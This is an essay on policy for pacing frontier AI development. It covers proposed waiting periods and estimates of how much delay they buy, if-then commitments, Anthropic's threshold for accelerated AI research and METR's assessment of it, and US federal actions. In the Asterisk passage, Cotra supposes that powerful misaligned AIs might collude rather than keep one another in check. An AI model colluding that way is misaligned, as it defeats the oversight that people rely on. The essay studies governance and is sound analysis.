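More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of ability is developed in a country or worldwide.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants a law that slows the most dangerous kind of progress. His main proposal would bar a company that has trained a much more capable model from using it to improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days. This would weaken the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January,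 to improve security and alignment, as Amodei explains in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Lifland used his group's model to estimate how much time each step would buy.

| Step | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months to a Superhuman AI Researcher, and 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
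| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| One training run delayed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |

The six-week delay does so little to postpone dangerous AI because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime and can put better methods into the next model when training starts. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both claims can be true, since a company can lose much of its lead in a delay that doesn't postpone dangerous AI for long.

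Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the critical level, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks at most. Lifland estimates a shorter delay, presumably because older models can continue the research during each wait, but still sees some value in the experiment as practice for a longer wait.

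They also disagree about what a law should limit. Amodei would let the government block models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, because risk assessment is too immature for officials to judge reliably whether a model is safe enough. A cap is easier to check, but it could end up like the EU's threshold if algorithms improve quickly.

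### Which measures depend on the date

The next table assumes that work starts in January 2027 and that AGI arrives at the end of the year shown. The lead times for state laws, new regulators, urgent security work and doctorates come from the cases in the previous section. The two months for testing is roughly how long Anthropic took to start working with outside evaluators. Lead times with an asterisk are judgements, as are all the ratings of value and cost.

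| Measure | Lead time | Value if AGI comes in 2027 | In 2032 | In 2045 | Cost if it never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 1 year by state law | Low | High | High | Very low |
| Independent testing | 2 months if a company agrees, 1 to 3.5 years for a regulator | Medium | High | High | Low |
| Cyber defence | 1 year for urgent work, several for old hospital systems* | Medium | High | High | None, if it prevents enough ordinary attacks |
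| Biological defence | Months for stockpiles*, years for disease monitoring* | Low | High | High | Low, since natural epidemics also happen |
| Training specialists | 1 year to retrain experts*, 5 to 7 for a doctorate | Low | Medium | High | Low |
| Support for workers | 1 to 3 years* | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Pacing development | Weeks for a company*, 1 year by state law | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
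| Full pause | Weeks for a company*, years for a treaty* | High, if others join in time | Medium | Low | Very high |

The first six measures are worth as much or more if AGI arrives later, because more of the work will be finished by then. Most of them would also do some good without AGI. A worker who loses a job to AI, for example, needs support whether or not that AI is general.

Pacing and pausing AI development early, by contrast, help less the further away AGI is. A one-year pause at the start of 2027 would double the time left to prepare if AGI would otherwise arrive at the end of that year. It would add about 17% if AGI were due at the end of 2032, and about 5% if it were due at the end of 2045. In that last case, the same pause would be more useful in 2044, when researchers could study AI much closer to the dangerous kind.

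The ratings assume that the measures are carried out well. An unenforced reporting law has little value at any date, and retraining workers for jobs that AI is about to take could be worse than no retraining.

The tools for a pause belong with the first six measures, unlike the pause itself, because developing them costs far less than pausing. They include ways to measure how much computing power a company uses and to check that a foreign data centre has stopped training.

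### Deciding now and paying later

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on what to do if a particular danger appears. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if AI reaches a stated capability or a stated warning sign appears. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through building a biological weapon until it has safeguards that reliably prevent this.

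In the 1976 vaccination programme, the government could have followed this approach by making and storing the vaccine, and starting injections only if the virus spread beyond Fort Dix. It would still have paid for the vaccine, but nobody would have suffered the side effects.

In general, the expected cost of such a promise is

*M* + *r* × *C*

where *M* is the cost of watching for the trigger and preparing the response, *r* is the probability of reaching the trigger, and *C* is the cost of the response. Suppose the response costs $100 billion, and preparation costs $1 billion. Someone who puts the chance of reaching the trigger at 2% expects to pay $3 billion, while someone who puts it at 80% expects to pay $81 billion. The second person will probably think the money well spent, because most of it goes on cases in which the danger is real.

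The trigger has to come early enough to leave time to respond. If a company needs three months to notice that a model has passed the threshold and nine months to secure its weights, models must pass the threshold at least a year before they become dangerous. If the company promised to start securing the weights only once they were dangerous, they would be exposed for a year.

A company can also rewrite its promises. In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A legislature can repeal a law too, but it has to do so in public, and a company bound by the law can't repeal it alone.

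### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. As Cotra summarises it, the company reaches its threshold for dramatic acceleration when it meets two conditions:

1. It observes or expects its AI to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

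Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that the trend must also seem likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues. A company can instead reach the broader threshold for automated research by building a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, but Anthropic says it isn't close to that.

Reaching the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety plans. Zinner writes that these plans include recording all critical AI development, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, doing ambitious security research, and testing alignment more systematically. In the policy, Anthropic recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but says it cannot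 commit to following them alone.

The dispute began with the models Anthropic had in July. The company's August risk report estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards "not crossed".

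On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, after METR published its wider assessment, Cotra argued that the company had already crossed it. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain about this. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

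Anthropic had good reason to take expectations into account, because benchmarks measure research that has already happened, and the company admitted that it had noticed a previous acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

More data might not have settled the matter sooner. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes Anthropic's threshold of 2. If the interval keeps the same proportions, a rule that applies unless the company can show that the true figure is below 2 would take effect at an estimate of about 1.4, while one that applies only if a regulator can show that the figure is above 2 would take effect at about 2.5. Whoever writes an if-then rule therefore has to decide who bears the burden of proof as well as what the threshold is.

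Irving sees this as a general weakness of conditional promises to pause, because they require companies to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to do. Anthropic did eventually act on such evidence, but the measures it had promised were much less demanding than a pause. If it had promised a stronger response, it would have had more reason to wait for proof.

### What rival camps accept, and what the United States has done

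A joint 2025 article in the magazine *Asterisk* lists points of agreement between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* beyond the transparency and auditing described earlier. Both sides accept that nobody has solved alignment, that spreading today's AI through the economy is generally good, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. The *AI 2027* side could therefore support wide use of current AI, and the *AI as Normal Technology* side could support watching for runaway research. The article does not settle how much to slow AI down.

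Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, shows why they still disagree about that. Narayanan accepts that his view assumes people can keep improving their defences as AI gets stronger, and that there will be a clear warning if this is failing. Cotra doubts the first assumption because powerful misaligned AIs might work together instead of keeping one another in check. Both assumptions are easier to test if independent experts can see what companies are building.

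Agreement on disclosure goes beyond those two groups. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball discussed proposals to make AI companies more open and to protect employees who report dangers.

Federal policy in 2026 has followed some of this agenda, mostly without binding rules. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. According to Amodei, the steps advocated in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence are similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Embedded evaluators and a hotline would both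 be useful whether AGI came in 2027 or 2045.

Testing before release is less settled. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

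Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to let states go further in most areas. He wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. Lifland supports the three requirements, and Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about the states and liability. Amodei would also let the government block dangerous models, but only through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions. In June the government showed it could already take models off the market without such a procedure.
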